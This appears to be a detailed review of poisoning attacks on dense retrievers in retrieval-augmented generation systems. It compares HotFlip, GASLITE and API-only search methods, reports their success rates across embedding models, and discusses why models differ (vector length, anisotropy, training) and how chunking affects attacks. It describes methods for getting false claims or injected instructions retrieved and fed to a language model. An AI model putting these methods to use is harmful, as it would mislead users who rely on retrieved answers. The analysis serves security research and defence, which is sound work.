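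Write g for that gradient, e for the current token's starting vector and e′ for the starting vector of a possible replacement. The swap changes the similarity by approximately

(e′ − e) · g

Suppose g is (0.1, −0.2) and e is (1, 1). The estimated effect is +0.2 for a replacement at (3, 1) and −0.2 for one at (1, 2), so only the first is worth trying. A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the entire vocabulary.

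The estimate is rough because it assumes that similarity changes linearly, and swapping a word is too large a change for that assumption to be accurate. Su and colleagues found that the best replacement ranked first by gradient only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. The program therefore computes the true similarity for a shortlist of candidates, keeps the best one if it improves the similarity, and moves on to another position. It repeats this thousands of times.

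Computing the gradient requires white-box access to the embedding model. The method doesn't optimize for readable sentences, so its output is mostly gibberish, with a few words related to the group's topic, such as basketball terms in a passage aimed at basketball questions.

### The 2023 attack

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) combined these steps into an attack on whole sets of queries. They grouped the training queries of Natural Questions with k-means, made one 50-token passage for each group, and added these to the corpus of 2.7 million passages. They then counted how many of 3,452 held-out test queries retrieved at least one poisoned passage in the top 20.

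A single adversarial passage was retrieved for 84.2% of the test queries on Contriever but for none on DPR. Adding more passages increased that share on every model. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack worked on at least half of the queries for all five retrievers tested.

The passages also worked on other subjects. Zhong and colleagues added 50 passages made for Contriever from Natural Questions to corpora from other fields. The passages were retrieved for 94.1% of finance queries, 97.2% of questions from the website Quora, and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers.

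Overlap between the query sets explains only part of this. When Zhong and colleagues inserted only the passage made for the group nearest to each test query, the success rate fell from 94.1% to 74.0% on the finance queries and from 76.1% to 28.6% on the scientific ones. Many queries had therefore retrieved passages aimed at unrelated groups.

A likely reason is vector length. The centroid argument was for a passage vector of length 1, but Contriever uses the dot product and doesn't fix the length. A very long vector can score high with almost any query that it points even slightly towards. When Zhong and colleagues limited passage vectors to a length of 1.75, the success rate of 50 passages on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Nearly all of Contriever's vulnerability in this test therefore came from length. The cross-domain results are all for Contriever, so they are weak evidence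 about models that use cosine similarity.

The passages in these experiments also contained no message. Zhong and colleagues tested passages that began with a fixed conspiracy claim, optimising only the rest of the text. On Contriever, one passage with the claim was retrieved for 11.7% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 84.2% without it. Ten passages together covered 59.6% of queries, compared with 98.1% without the claim.

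The same approach failed against BM25. The passages with the highest average BM25 score for a group of queries consisted of one word repeated 50 times, and none reached the top 20 for any query. BM25 matches words, so there is no middle position between queries that share a topic but few words.

### Repeating the experiment

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code. The table compares their top-20 success rates on Natural Questions with those originally published.

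| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

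Li and colleagues' rerun reproduced most of the results, with one large exception, the version of Contriever with further training. They suspect a typo in the original figure of 0.5%, but one typo can't fully explain the difference, since all six of their results for this model, on two datasets, are higher than the published ones. On MS MARCO, for example, 50 passages reached 95.3% of queries in the rerun and 34.9% in the original. This model seems considerably more vulnerable than the 2023 paper suggested.

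Li and colleagues also used the centroid to speed up the attack. The original program computed a gradient for each query in a batch and averaged the gradients. Theirs averaged the queries' embeddings and computed one gradient, which cut the time per passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes. The faster version did about as well overall and somewhat better on ANCE, where 50 passages reached 43.4% of queries. Its results with a single passage depended heavily on the random starting text. On Contriever, one passage reached an average of 73.1% of queries over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points.

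Both versions still need a large sample of real queries, which an outsider may not have. Li and colleagues therefore tried an attack that uses no queries. They grouped the passages of the corpus and targeted the centroid of each group, which should also be close to some of the queries that the group's passages answer.

They tested it on two small collections, one of 8,674 arguments and one of 57,638 texts about finance. Both versions of Contriever retrieved poisoned passages for more than 80% of queries when these passages made up 0.01% of the corpus, roughly one passage in the first collection and six in the second. Even much larger numbers of passages had little effect on DPR or the newer retriever Dragon+.

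Vector length probably explains much of this difference. In the collection of arguments, the poisoned passages for Contriever had an average norm of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. A poisoned passage with a cosine of only 0.15 would therefore score about as high as an ordinary one with a cosine of 0.75. For Dragon+, the norms were 70.87 and 65.65, so length gave the attacker almost no advantage. The attack also requires different knowledge, since the attacker now needs a good sample of the corpus.

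Corpus size can also matter. Su and colleagues tested HotFlip and an improved version of it on samples of 10,000 passages. On ANCE, a single HotFlip passage was retrieved for about 66% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 1% in the two studies that used the full corpus. A smaller sample contains fewer good answers, so a passage can be retrieved with a lower similarity to the query. PoisonedRAG hardly depended on corpus size, presumably because its passages were already closer to their questions than most genuine answers were, an advantage that a passage aimed at the middle of many queries doesn't have.

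HotFlip also works on some newer retrievers built from large language models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that HotFlip's success on held-out queries varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of passages.

### A known query, a known topic, or almost nothing

Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that few real attackers want to reach either one exact query or all queries. For example, someone spreading a false claim about a public figure wants to reach people who ask about that figure. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a stronger attack, GASLITE, at three levels of attacker knowledge.

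Like the faster version by Li and colleagues, GASLITE aims at the centroid and uses gradients to choose words. It makes several replacements for each gradient it computes, and it averages the gradient over slightly altered versions of the text to make the estimates more reliable. An attacker can insert only text, which the search system may split into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised, changing the embedding. GASLITE fixes this flaw in the older attack by discarding candidates whose tokens would change. In a test on one topic, removing any one of these three features lowered the success rate from 84.6% to between 71.2% and 80.7%.

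Each poisoned passage opened with a fixed negative statement, followed by 100 optimised tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif added these to the 8.8 million passages in the MS MARCO corpus and counted an attack as successful if a poisoned passage reached the top ten results. They tested nine popular open retrievers, most with about 110 million parameters.

**A known query.** They made one passage for each of 50 queries. Every passage ranked first for its query on all nine models. The opening statement alone never reached the top ten. Adding a copy of the query to the statement, much as the black-box version of PoisonedRAG does, brought it into the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model. The 96% was on Contriever, the retriever in PoisonedRAG's main experiment, so copying the query may work less well on other retrievers than that experiment suggests.

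**A known topic.** They chose eight topics, including Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and the city of Boston, each with between 116 and 494 queries in MS MARCO. They used half of each topic's queries to make the passages and the other half to test them. With ten passages per topic, or about one for every 880,000 in the corpus, the average success rate was above 50% on six of the nine models.

The optimised text made a large difference. On E5, a single GASLITE passage was retrieved for 42.6% of a topic's test queries on average. A single passage from the attack by Zhong and colleagues was retrieved for 17.4%, and one filled with copies of the attacker's sample queries was retrieved for none. The passage of copied queries is on the right topic, but its embedding is evidently not close enough to the centroid for it to outrank passages that answer the queries.

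The test might have been too easy, since similar versions of a popular query could appear in both halves. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked this on two topics by keeping only the 30% of test queries least similar to anything the attacker had used. Success fell from 72% to 59% for mortgages and from 64% to 57% for iPhones. Near-duplicates therefore explain some of the attack's success, but most of it remains without them.

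The attacker doesn't necessarily need real queries either. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write about 250 queries for each topic, and passages made from these sometimes did about as well as passages made from real ones. (The results depended heavily on the quality of the invented queries.)

A poisoned passage can still do harm if it ranks below the top ten. With ten poisoned passages per topic, at least one ranked in the top 100 for nearly every test query on all nine models. A system that fetches a long list of candidates and passes it to a reranker will therefore often include a poisoned passage in that list.

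Newer models are also vulnerable. Ten passages were retrieved for an average of 43% of a topic's queries on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 20% on Stella, a larger model that also started as a language model. *TROPT* (2026) reports a later version of the topic experiment, which used 61 queries about Harry Potter to make ten passages and 62 others to test them. The poisoned passages reached the top ten for most of the test queries.

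In another test, the attacker wanted to reach any query but knew almost nothing about the queries beyond a random sample of 25,000 from MS MARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the attacker's passages on about 7,000 other queries. A single passage generally achieved nothing. With 100 passages, the success rate was 93.6% on Contriever and 53.9% on its further-trained version, but between 0.5% and 18.6% on the other seven models.

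### Why broad query sets are harder

Searches about mortgages, frogs and film stars have much less in common than searches about mortgages alone, so their centroid is short. In the extreme case, the queries are all at right angles to one another. We can then rotate the axes so that each query lies along its own axis, and a passage's similarity to each query is one of its coordinates. If the passage has length 1, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so at most four coordinates can be 0.5 or more. If every query had a threshold of 0.5, reaching 100 such queries would take at least 25 passages.

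Real queries aren't perpendicular, and k-means groups similar ones, so an attacker can do better than this. But as the queries' subjects become more varied, the attacker must either insert more passages or accept a lower average similarity to each group.

The attack can also fail because the program doesn't find a text close enough to the target. To separate the two causes, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect search by inserting vectors pointing exactly at the centroids of the query groups, instead of text. The table gives the top-ten success rates.

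| Retriever | Known topic, 1 passage | Known topic, 10 passages | Broad queries, 100 passages | Broad queries, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever, further trained | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| mMPNet | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
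| GTR-T5 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

On MiniLM and aMPNet, even the ideal vectors reached hardly any of the broad queries, because 100 centroids don't come close enough to most of them. A better method of crafting passages would barely help an attacker against these models. On Arctic and E5, the ideal vectors did four to five times as well as the passages GASLITE produced, so a better method could raise the low success rates considerably. Those rates are therefore weak evidence of safety.

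For known topics, GASLITE achieved most of what the ideal vectors did on every model. Ben-Tov and Sharif call this near-ideal performance, which is fair if the attacker aims at centroids. Other vectors could do better than these ideal ones, because a centroid maximises the average similarity, not the number of thresholds a passage beats. The ideal vectors' low scores on broad queries also contradict a claim in the same paper that fully maximising the average similarity guarantees a place in the top results.

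For models that use the dot product, the simulation also depends on the length of the ideal vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose a length that 99% of ordinary passages don't exceed. A real attack can produce longer vectors and therefore outperform the simulation.

Because the simulation skips the slow search for text, it can also estimate the effect of attacks that would take too long to run. GASLITE needs nearly an hour per passage on a single graphics card for a model the size of E5, so 1,000 passages would take about 40 days. In the simulation, using 1,000 vectors instead of 100 raised the success rate on broad queries, with still only about 0.01% of the corpus poisoned.

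## Why are some embedding models easier to poison than others?

A single GASLITE passage per topic reached the top ten for 99.9% of test queries on Contriever but only 5.0% on aMPNet. Neither size nor search quality explains the gap. Both models have 109 million parameters and produce vectors of 768 numbers. Contriever's further-trained version is about as good as aMPNet at ordinary MS MARCO searches (nDCG@10 of 40.7 and 39.7), yet the attack still reached the top ten for 99.2% of queries on it.

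Researchers have looked for the cause in the scoring formula, the shape of the embedding space, the training data and the type of network. None of these explains every model's vulnerability.

### Long vectors and the dot product

If a system ranks by dot product, a passage with a long vector can outrank one whose vector is closer in direction to the query's. For a query vector of length 1, a passage vector with length 3 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 1.5, while one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.95 scores 0.95.

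Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE exploits this. On dot-product models, the poisoned passages had larger norms than ordinary passages, and the attack succeeded more often on models where those norms were larger. In one of their examples, the query asks for the name of a film cowboy's horse. On the further-trained Contriever, the best genuine passage scores 1.97, an exact copy of the query would score 2.36, and the poisoned passage scores 4.29. The copy's score is the query's dot product with itself, so the query's norm is √2.36, or about 1.53. Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two norms, the poisoned passage must have a norm of at least 4.29/1.53, or about 2.8. Under cosine similarity, no passage can outscore a copy of the query in a model that encodes queries and passages the same way.

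Two pairs of models support this explanation. E5 and the further-trained Contriever both start from BERT, average their token vectors and do about equally well in ordinary searches. One passage per topic reached 42.6% of queries on E5, which uses cosine similarity, and 99.2% on Contriever, which uses the dot product. aMPNet and mMPNet also share a pretrained network, and the rate was 5.0% on aMPNet, which uses cosine similarity, and 24.7% on mMPNet, which uses the dot product. The models in each pair were also trained differently, however, which could explain part of these differences.

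The rest of the evidence is weaker. Across GASLITE's nine models, the average single-passage rate was 63% for the four that use the dot product and 26% for the five that use cosine similarity. Without the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product average falls to 27%. The two remaining dot-product models, ANCE and mMPNet, were harder to poison than Arctic and E5, which use cosine similarity.

Layer normalisation, the last step in ANCE, probably keeps the attack from producing longer vectors. It shifts and scales the numbers in each vector so that every vector has the same mean and spread. Learned adjustments follow, but the vectors should still have similar norms, so the dot product ranks passages much as the cosine would. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open what prevents longer vectors in mMPNet.

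A dot product therefore helps an attacker only if some text produces a long vector. On Contriever, many texts evidently do, and limiting vector length removed nearly all of the 2023 attack's success.

### Crowded directions

E5 was much easier to poison than MiniLM, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest anisotropy as an explanation. Random pairs of texts have high cosine similarities in E5 but not in MiniLM, and across the models they tested, more anisotropic spaces tended to be easier to attack. Vector length can't explain the difference between E5 and MiniLM, since both use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

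Another of their experiments allows a rough check. As a control, they measured the average cosine similarity between 50 queries and unrelated toxic statements. The table shows this average alongside the success rate of one passage per topic, for the five models that use cosine similarity.

| Model | Query and unrelated statement | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 42.6% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 17.0% |
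| Arctic | 0.17 | 51.4% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 12.4% |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 5.0% |

The two models with cosines near 0 were the hardest to poison, but Arctic was the easiest despite its fairly low cosine. The correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with five models. The cosine also isn't quite the measure Ben-Tov and Sharif used, because a model that keeps queries apart from other texts would have a low cosine even if its passages were crowded together.

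Their intuition is that it takes more poisoned passages to cover queries spread over a wider region. But genuine passages also score higher when embeddings are close together.

A simple model shows when crowding would still help. Suppose every vector consists of 0.8 times a direction that all texts share, plus 0.6 times a direction of its own, at right angles to the shared one. The cosine between two texts is then

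0.64 + 0.36c

where c is the cosine between their own directions. Unrelated texts have c = 0 and a cosine of 0.64. If the poisoned passage has the same mix as other texts, crowding makes no difference, because the passage with the highest c still ranks first.

An attacker can do better with a passage that points entirely in the shared direction. It has a cosine of 0.8 with every query. The next table compares it with a genuine passage that is just inside the top k and has c = 0.4. In the second row, the shared part is 0.3 instead of 0.8.

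| Shared part | Two unrelated texts | Genuine passage, c = 0.4 | Passage in the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

This one passage enters the top k for every query in the crowded space and for none in the other space. But if the genuine passage had c = 0.5, it would score 0.82 in the crowded space, and the attack would fail there too. If the shared part has size s, the attack works as long as c is below s/(1 + s), which is never more than 0.5. Crowding can therefore help an attacker a great deal, but only when genuine passages aren't much closer to their queries than unrelated texts are.

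In E5, unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.69 with each other, so each would have a cosine of about √0.69, or 0.83, with the direction they all share. A passage pointing in that direction would score about 0.83 with every query. That is lower than the best genuine passages in the two E5 examples that Ben-Tov and Sharif print, which score 0.91 and 0.86. This fits their finding that a single passage generally achieved nothing against broad queries. Queries on one topic have more in common than this general direction, so a passage aimed at them can score higher.

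Ben-Tov and Sharif also connect the attack to hubness. A passage with a high average similarity to many queries is an artificial hub, and they suggest that models differ in how easily an attacker can create one. Their evidence is the same relationship between average cosines and attack success, which doesn't distinguish hubness from anisotropy. They report that the similarity measure and the geometry correlate with vulnerability, and leave the question of cause to later work.

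*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* adds more evidence, also mostly correlational. Across seven retrievers, not including Contriever, the average cosine similarity between MS MARCO passages had a correlation of 0.91 with the success of poisoning. But four of the seven had success rates below 1% even with 50 poisoned passages, so the correlation depends heavily on the other three. The study doesn't highlight a significant correlation of this kind on its other two datasets. It also used IsoScore to measure isotropy, which is how evenly the embeddings use all the dimensions. More isotropic models tended to be easier to poison, the opposite of what one would expect if isotropy protected them, but these correlations weren't significant.

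The same study also tried to change the geometry directly by giving a small Qwen3 embedding model more training, with a penalty for high cosines between documents. On a collection of finance texts, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while search quality stayed the same. The model was no better at handling misspelled or reworded queries. The reported test covered only changes to queries, so it doesn't show whether spreading the vectors out would make poisoning harder.

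### Contriever's training and its place in the literature

Of the nine models GASLITE tested, only the original Contriever hadn't been trained on MS MARCO, the source of the test queries. Its nDCG@10 on MS MARCO is 20.6, compared with 36.5 to 41.8 for the others. A single passage of sample queries copied from a topic was retrieved for 16.4% of the topic's other queries on Contriever, and for none on the other eight models.

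Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that retrievers are more vulnerable on queries unlike those in their training data. This is plausible because a model that ranks genuine answers badly may also give them scores that are easy to beat. Training on MS MARCO made Contriever considerably harder to attack with broad queries, but it barely affected the topic attack. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* uses the version trained on MS MARCO, and 50 passages still reached 89.3% of MS MARCO queries. Unfamiliar queries can therefore explain only part of Contriever's weakness.

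Many poisoning papers, including PoisonedRAG, test mainly on Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif warn isn't representative. When they tested copied queries, the success rate was 96% on Contriever but averaged 51% on the other eight models.

This doesn't justify halving PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate, because its passages opened with the question, made a claim about the same subject, and came in groups of five, all of which should help retrieval. Still, a success rate measured only on Contriever is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The two models that were hardest to poison for a topic, MiniLM and aMPNet, were also the most downloaded of the nine on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. By August 2024, they had 301 million and 193 million downloads, respectively.

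The choice of attack can also distort comparisons, because a low success rate may reflect the attack's weaknesses more than the model's resistance. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used the 2023 attack on known queries, it reached the top ten for 100% of queries on MiniLM and 35% on E5, so E5 looked much safer. With GASLITE, the figure was 100% on both, and E5 was the easier target for attacks on topics. They attribute the older attack's failures mainly to the token-splitting flaw that GASLITE fixes.

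### Retrievers built from language models

In 2025, Li and colleagues noticed that HotFlip worked less well on newer retrievers. In April 2026, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* extended the test to six retrievers built from large language models, along with Contriever and BGE-M3, which use the older encoder design.

The researchers repeated the 2023 HotFlip attack with full access to each model's weights. They inserted 10 or 50 passages, each 50 tokens long, into the corpora of Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, then counted how many held-out queries retrieved at least one inserted passage in the top 20. The table gives the averages over five runs with 50 passages.

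| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, further trained | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
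| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ten passages, no rate for a language-model-based retriever was above 16%.

The study concludes that the strongest of these retrievers are more robust than the older encoders. That is true of the models in the table, but the table includes only two older encoders, and one of them is Contriever. The other, BGE-M3, did about as well as DIVER on Natural Questions. DPR, an encoder from 2020, had a rate of 7.0% in the rerun by Li and colleagues, lower than the rates of three of the six newer models on Natural Questions.

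Models of the same type can also differ greatly. Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed both build on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, but ReasonEmbed's developers trained it for questions that require reasoning. On MS MARCO, the attack reached 0.3% of queries on Qwen3 and 10.1% on ReasonEmbed. Training evidently matters a lot here, although the study doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible. The dataset also matters. Linq looks almost immune on MS MARCO, but the attack reached 43.8% of queries on HotpotQA.

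Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally harder to poison. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion, though on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly harder to poison than the largest. The larger models also produce vectors with more dimensions, so parameter count may not explain the difference. Size also predicts little outside this family. MiniLM has 23 million parameters and 384 dimensions, the fewest of the nine models GASLITE tested, but was the second hardest to poison for a topic.

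GTE's perfect record is the most puzzling result. Unlike most retrievers built from language models, GTE lets each token draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The researchers gave a small Qwen3 model the same ability and retrained it, but found no consistent gain in robustness. They note that the change might need far more training to have an effect. They couldn't trace the cause further because GTE's full training details aren't public.

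A rate of zero could mean that no short text gets close enough to many queries at once, or that HotFlip failed to find one. The second possibility is worth checking because, on Arctic, the ideal vectors reached over four times as many broad queries as GASLITE's passages. Simulating ideal vectors on GTE would show whether its geometry prevents poisoning or only makes the right words harder to find.

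Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE itself on three newer models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella, and GTE-ModernBERT, an encoder different from the GTE in the table. For known queries, the poisoned passage reached the top ten every time on all three. In the topic test, the Qwen3 model's rate was between MiniLM's and GTR-T5's, and Stella's was lower than any of the original nine models' rates. Ben-Tov and Sharif believe that adapting GASLITE to larger models would raise Stella's rate.

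So none of these models protected a query that the attacker knew exactly. They had an advantage only against attacks on many queries at once, and its size varied widely.

The passages rarely work on any model except the one they were made for. In the 2026 study, the researchers inserted the 50 passages made for each retriever into the corpora of all the others. Success was below 1% for every pair of models on all three datasets, even when the target was Contriever. Zhong and colleagues found much the same in 2023, with rates below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever. Clustering of queries by topic therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain why models are vulnerable, since a passage from the middle of a cluster would then be expected to work on several of them. HotFlip finds odd combinations of words that only one model places there. An attacker could instead train a copy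 of the target model and attack that, but the 2026 study didn't test this method.

### Retrieval without a single passage vector

ColBERT, a retriever from 2020, stores one vector for every token in a passage instead of one vector for the whole passage. To score a passage, it finds the best match in the passage for each token in the query and adds up those matches:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and pⱼ that of the j-th passage token.

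This makes a position in the middle less useful. Suppose a query has two tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A passage with a token at each of these positions scores 1 + 1 = 2. A passage whose tokens are all at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them, scores only 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. A poisoned passage therefore needs good matches for many individual words, and a longer passage has room for more of them.

Zhong and colleagues adapted their attack to ColBERT and tested it on Natural Questions. With 50 passages, the attack succeeded on 11.5% of queries when each passage was 50 tokens long and on 20.1% when each was 250 tokens long. A single passage succeeded on only 0.1% at either length. On the further-trained Contriever, making passages longer than 20 tokens didn't help, as 50 passages succeeded on 81.6% of queries at 20 tokens and 79.2% at 100.

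ColBERT was fairly resistant to this attack, but not exceptionally, since DPR's rates with 50 passages were in a similar range. The 250-token passages are a normal size for a chunk, so their length alone wouldn't reveal them. Zhong and colleagues didn't test an attack on a known query. ColBERT's scoring would probably offer little protection in that case, because a copy of the query inside a passage gives every query token a close match.

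The attack had a 0% success rate on BM25, including with passages made for Contriever. This doesn't show that BM25 resists poisoning in general, because the attack maximised the average score over a group of queries. The words such queries share are often common ones, such as "what", which BM25 gives little weight.

If the attacker knows the query, the obvious method is keyword stuffing, which means filling a passage with the words a user is expected to type. Suppose the query is "What are the museum's Sunday hours?" and the corpus has 1,000 documents. "What" occurs in 500 of them, and "museum", "Sunday" and "hours" occur in 10 each. With k = 1.2, base-10 logarithms and passages of average length, BM25 gives these scores (ignoring the other words in the query):

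| Query words in the passage | Score |
|---|---|
| "What" 50 times | 0.29 |
| "Museum" 50 times | 1.95 |
| "Museum", "Sunday" and "hours", once each | 2.73 |
| "Museum", "Sunday" and "hours", three times each | 4.29 |

A genuine passage that contains each of the three rare words once will easily outscore a passage made of 50 copies of "what". But a false passage that uses each of them three times will outscore the genuine one, and an attacker can write it without access to any model.

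## How much must an attacker know, and does poisoning survive a full pipeline?

Unlike keyword stuffing, most of the attacks on embeddings described so far use the embedding model's weights to choose words. Many of the tests also stop once the poisoned passage reaches the top k. A real operator may use a commercial model whose weights are secret, and may split, filter and reorder text before a language model receives it. Either the secret weights or the extra processing could defeat an attack that works in a simpler test.

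### Finding the words through an API

An attacker with only API access can measure how close a draft is to a question, but can't compute the gradient that guides a white-box attack. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this limitation matters little when the attacker knows the question.

Their attacker wants the system to retrieve an instruction to the language model, a, which has nothing to do with the question q. The attacker therefore puts a short string of tokens x in front of it and looks for the string that maximises

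f(x) = cos( E(q), E(x ⊕ a) )

where E is the embedding model and ⊕ again joins two texts. The search uses the cross-entropy method, a general technique that researchers first developed for simulating rare events:

1. The program gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each position in the string.
2. It draws a batch of strings at random from these probabilities and gets a score for each through the API.
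3. It keeps the best-scoring strings and raises the probabilities of the tokens in them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and finally returns the best string.

Suppose "museum" comes first in 1% of the strings in a batch but in 5% of the best ones. If the program moves halfway towards 5%, "museum" will come first in about 3% of the next batch. After a few dozen rounds, the useful tokens dominate.

An attacker's search takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. That costs $0.21 per question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and at most $0.76 with the other commercial models tested. The calls go to the company that sells the embeddings, so the operator of the search system cannot notice them.

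Chang and colleagues ran the attack on 100 questions from each of 11 collections, with one poisoned passage per question. On seven collections, adding a string of 5 to 10 tokens put the passage in the top five almost every time. On MS MARCO and a collection of arguments, it took about 15 tokens to put it there more than 80% of the time. Without the added string, the system never retrieved the instruction. PoisonedRAG's false claims did much better on their own, presumably because, unlike the instruction, they were about the question's subject.

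The attack's success depended on how close the fifth-best genuine passage was to the question. On MS MARCO, the cosine similarity between that passage and the question averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

In their abstract, Chang and colleagues claim near-100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models", but they didn't test every combination. They tested the 11 collections with one small open model, and the eight models on one collection of about 58,000 finance texts. Retrieval success there was 90% for OpenAI's model and 100% for the other seven.

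An attacker with API access can also target a whole topic. The ten-passage Harry Potter test in *TROPT* used GASLITE, with full access to the weights, to generate passages for the open model E5. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it used random search, which needs scores but no gradients. On both models, at least one poisoned passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the test queries, so keeping the weights secret gave OpenAI's model little protection here. The test covered only one topic, though, and didn't include a language model's answers.

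Better retrieval doesn't necessarily produce more false answers. In one test on Natural Questions, Chang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a false claim and gave the retrieved passages to Llama 2, an open language model from 2023. A two-token string led to the attacker's answer for 58% of questions, the same rate as PoisonedRAG's longer string, which is a copy of the question.

### Attacking with the wrong model

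API access only helps if the attacker knows which model the system uses. The HotFlip passages of 2023 had success rates below 0.5% on models other than the one they were made for. Chang and colleagues got much higher rates in the same kind of test. The table shows how often each model retrieved passages made for it, and how often, on average, it retrieved passages made for the other seven.

| Model used for the search | Passages made for it | Passages made for other models |
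|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen text-embedding-v4 | 100% | 81% |
| Voyage voyage-3.5-lite | 100% | 50% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 100% | 46% |
| Contriever, further trained | 100% | 34% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 90% | 20% |

How well a poisoned passage transfers between models seems to depend more on which model runs the search than on whether the two models belong to the same family, though Chang and colleagues emphasise how well passages transfer within the Qwen family. Passages made for Contriever, an older and very different model, worked 90% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model, while passages made for the Qwen models worked only 30% to 40% of the time on Contriever. All the underlying figures are multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten questions.

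These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the task was easier. Each passage had to suit one known question in a much smaller collection, whereas a HotFlip passage had to suit many queries and outrank passages from a corpus of millions. A string chosen for a single question also probably contains words that most models would treat as related to it.

Translation between embedding spaces gives another reason to expect some transfer. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text in both spaces. This is possible because separately trained models arrange ordinary texts in similar patterns. So a naturally worded passage that lies close to a question in one model will probably lie close to it in others.

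This similarity may be less useful to an attacker who uses odd strings of tokens. The translator is trained on ordinary texts, while the position of an odd string may depend on the quirks of a single model. Translation also produces only a vector, so the attacker still has to find a text that the target model places there. An attacker who doesn't know the model may do better by using plain language and including a copy of the question.

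### Cutting up the poisoned text

Once the text is in the corpus, the operator's software cuts it into chunks. If it cuts between a copied question and the false claim that follows, the chunk with the question may rank high enough to be retrieved while the chunk with the claim does not.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much similarity a poisoned document loses this way. They divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.32 with 128-character chunks and about 0.7 with 512-character chunks.

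These chunks are very short, at about 20 words for 128 characters and 85 for 512, while the usual chunk of 200 to 300 tokens has roughly 150 to 225 words. The low ratios are also hard to explain. In PoisonedRAG's original experiments, a black-box passage was the question followed by a claim of about 30 words, so it should usually fit into 512 characters. Even a 128-character chunk could hold a typical question from Natural Questions, which should keep the chunk's similarity to that question high. Nie and colleagues may have used longer documents, but they don't report the lengths.

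Chunking can also join poisoned text to the text before it, which moves it away from the start of the chunk. Chang and colleagues tested this by moving their optimised strings to later positions without changing them. Most of the eight models still retrieved the passage more than half the time. On OpenAI's model, the success rate fell from 80% to almost 0 when the string started 20 tokens in. It recovered to 60% when they optimised the string for a position at the end of the text.

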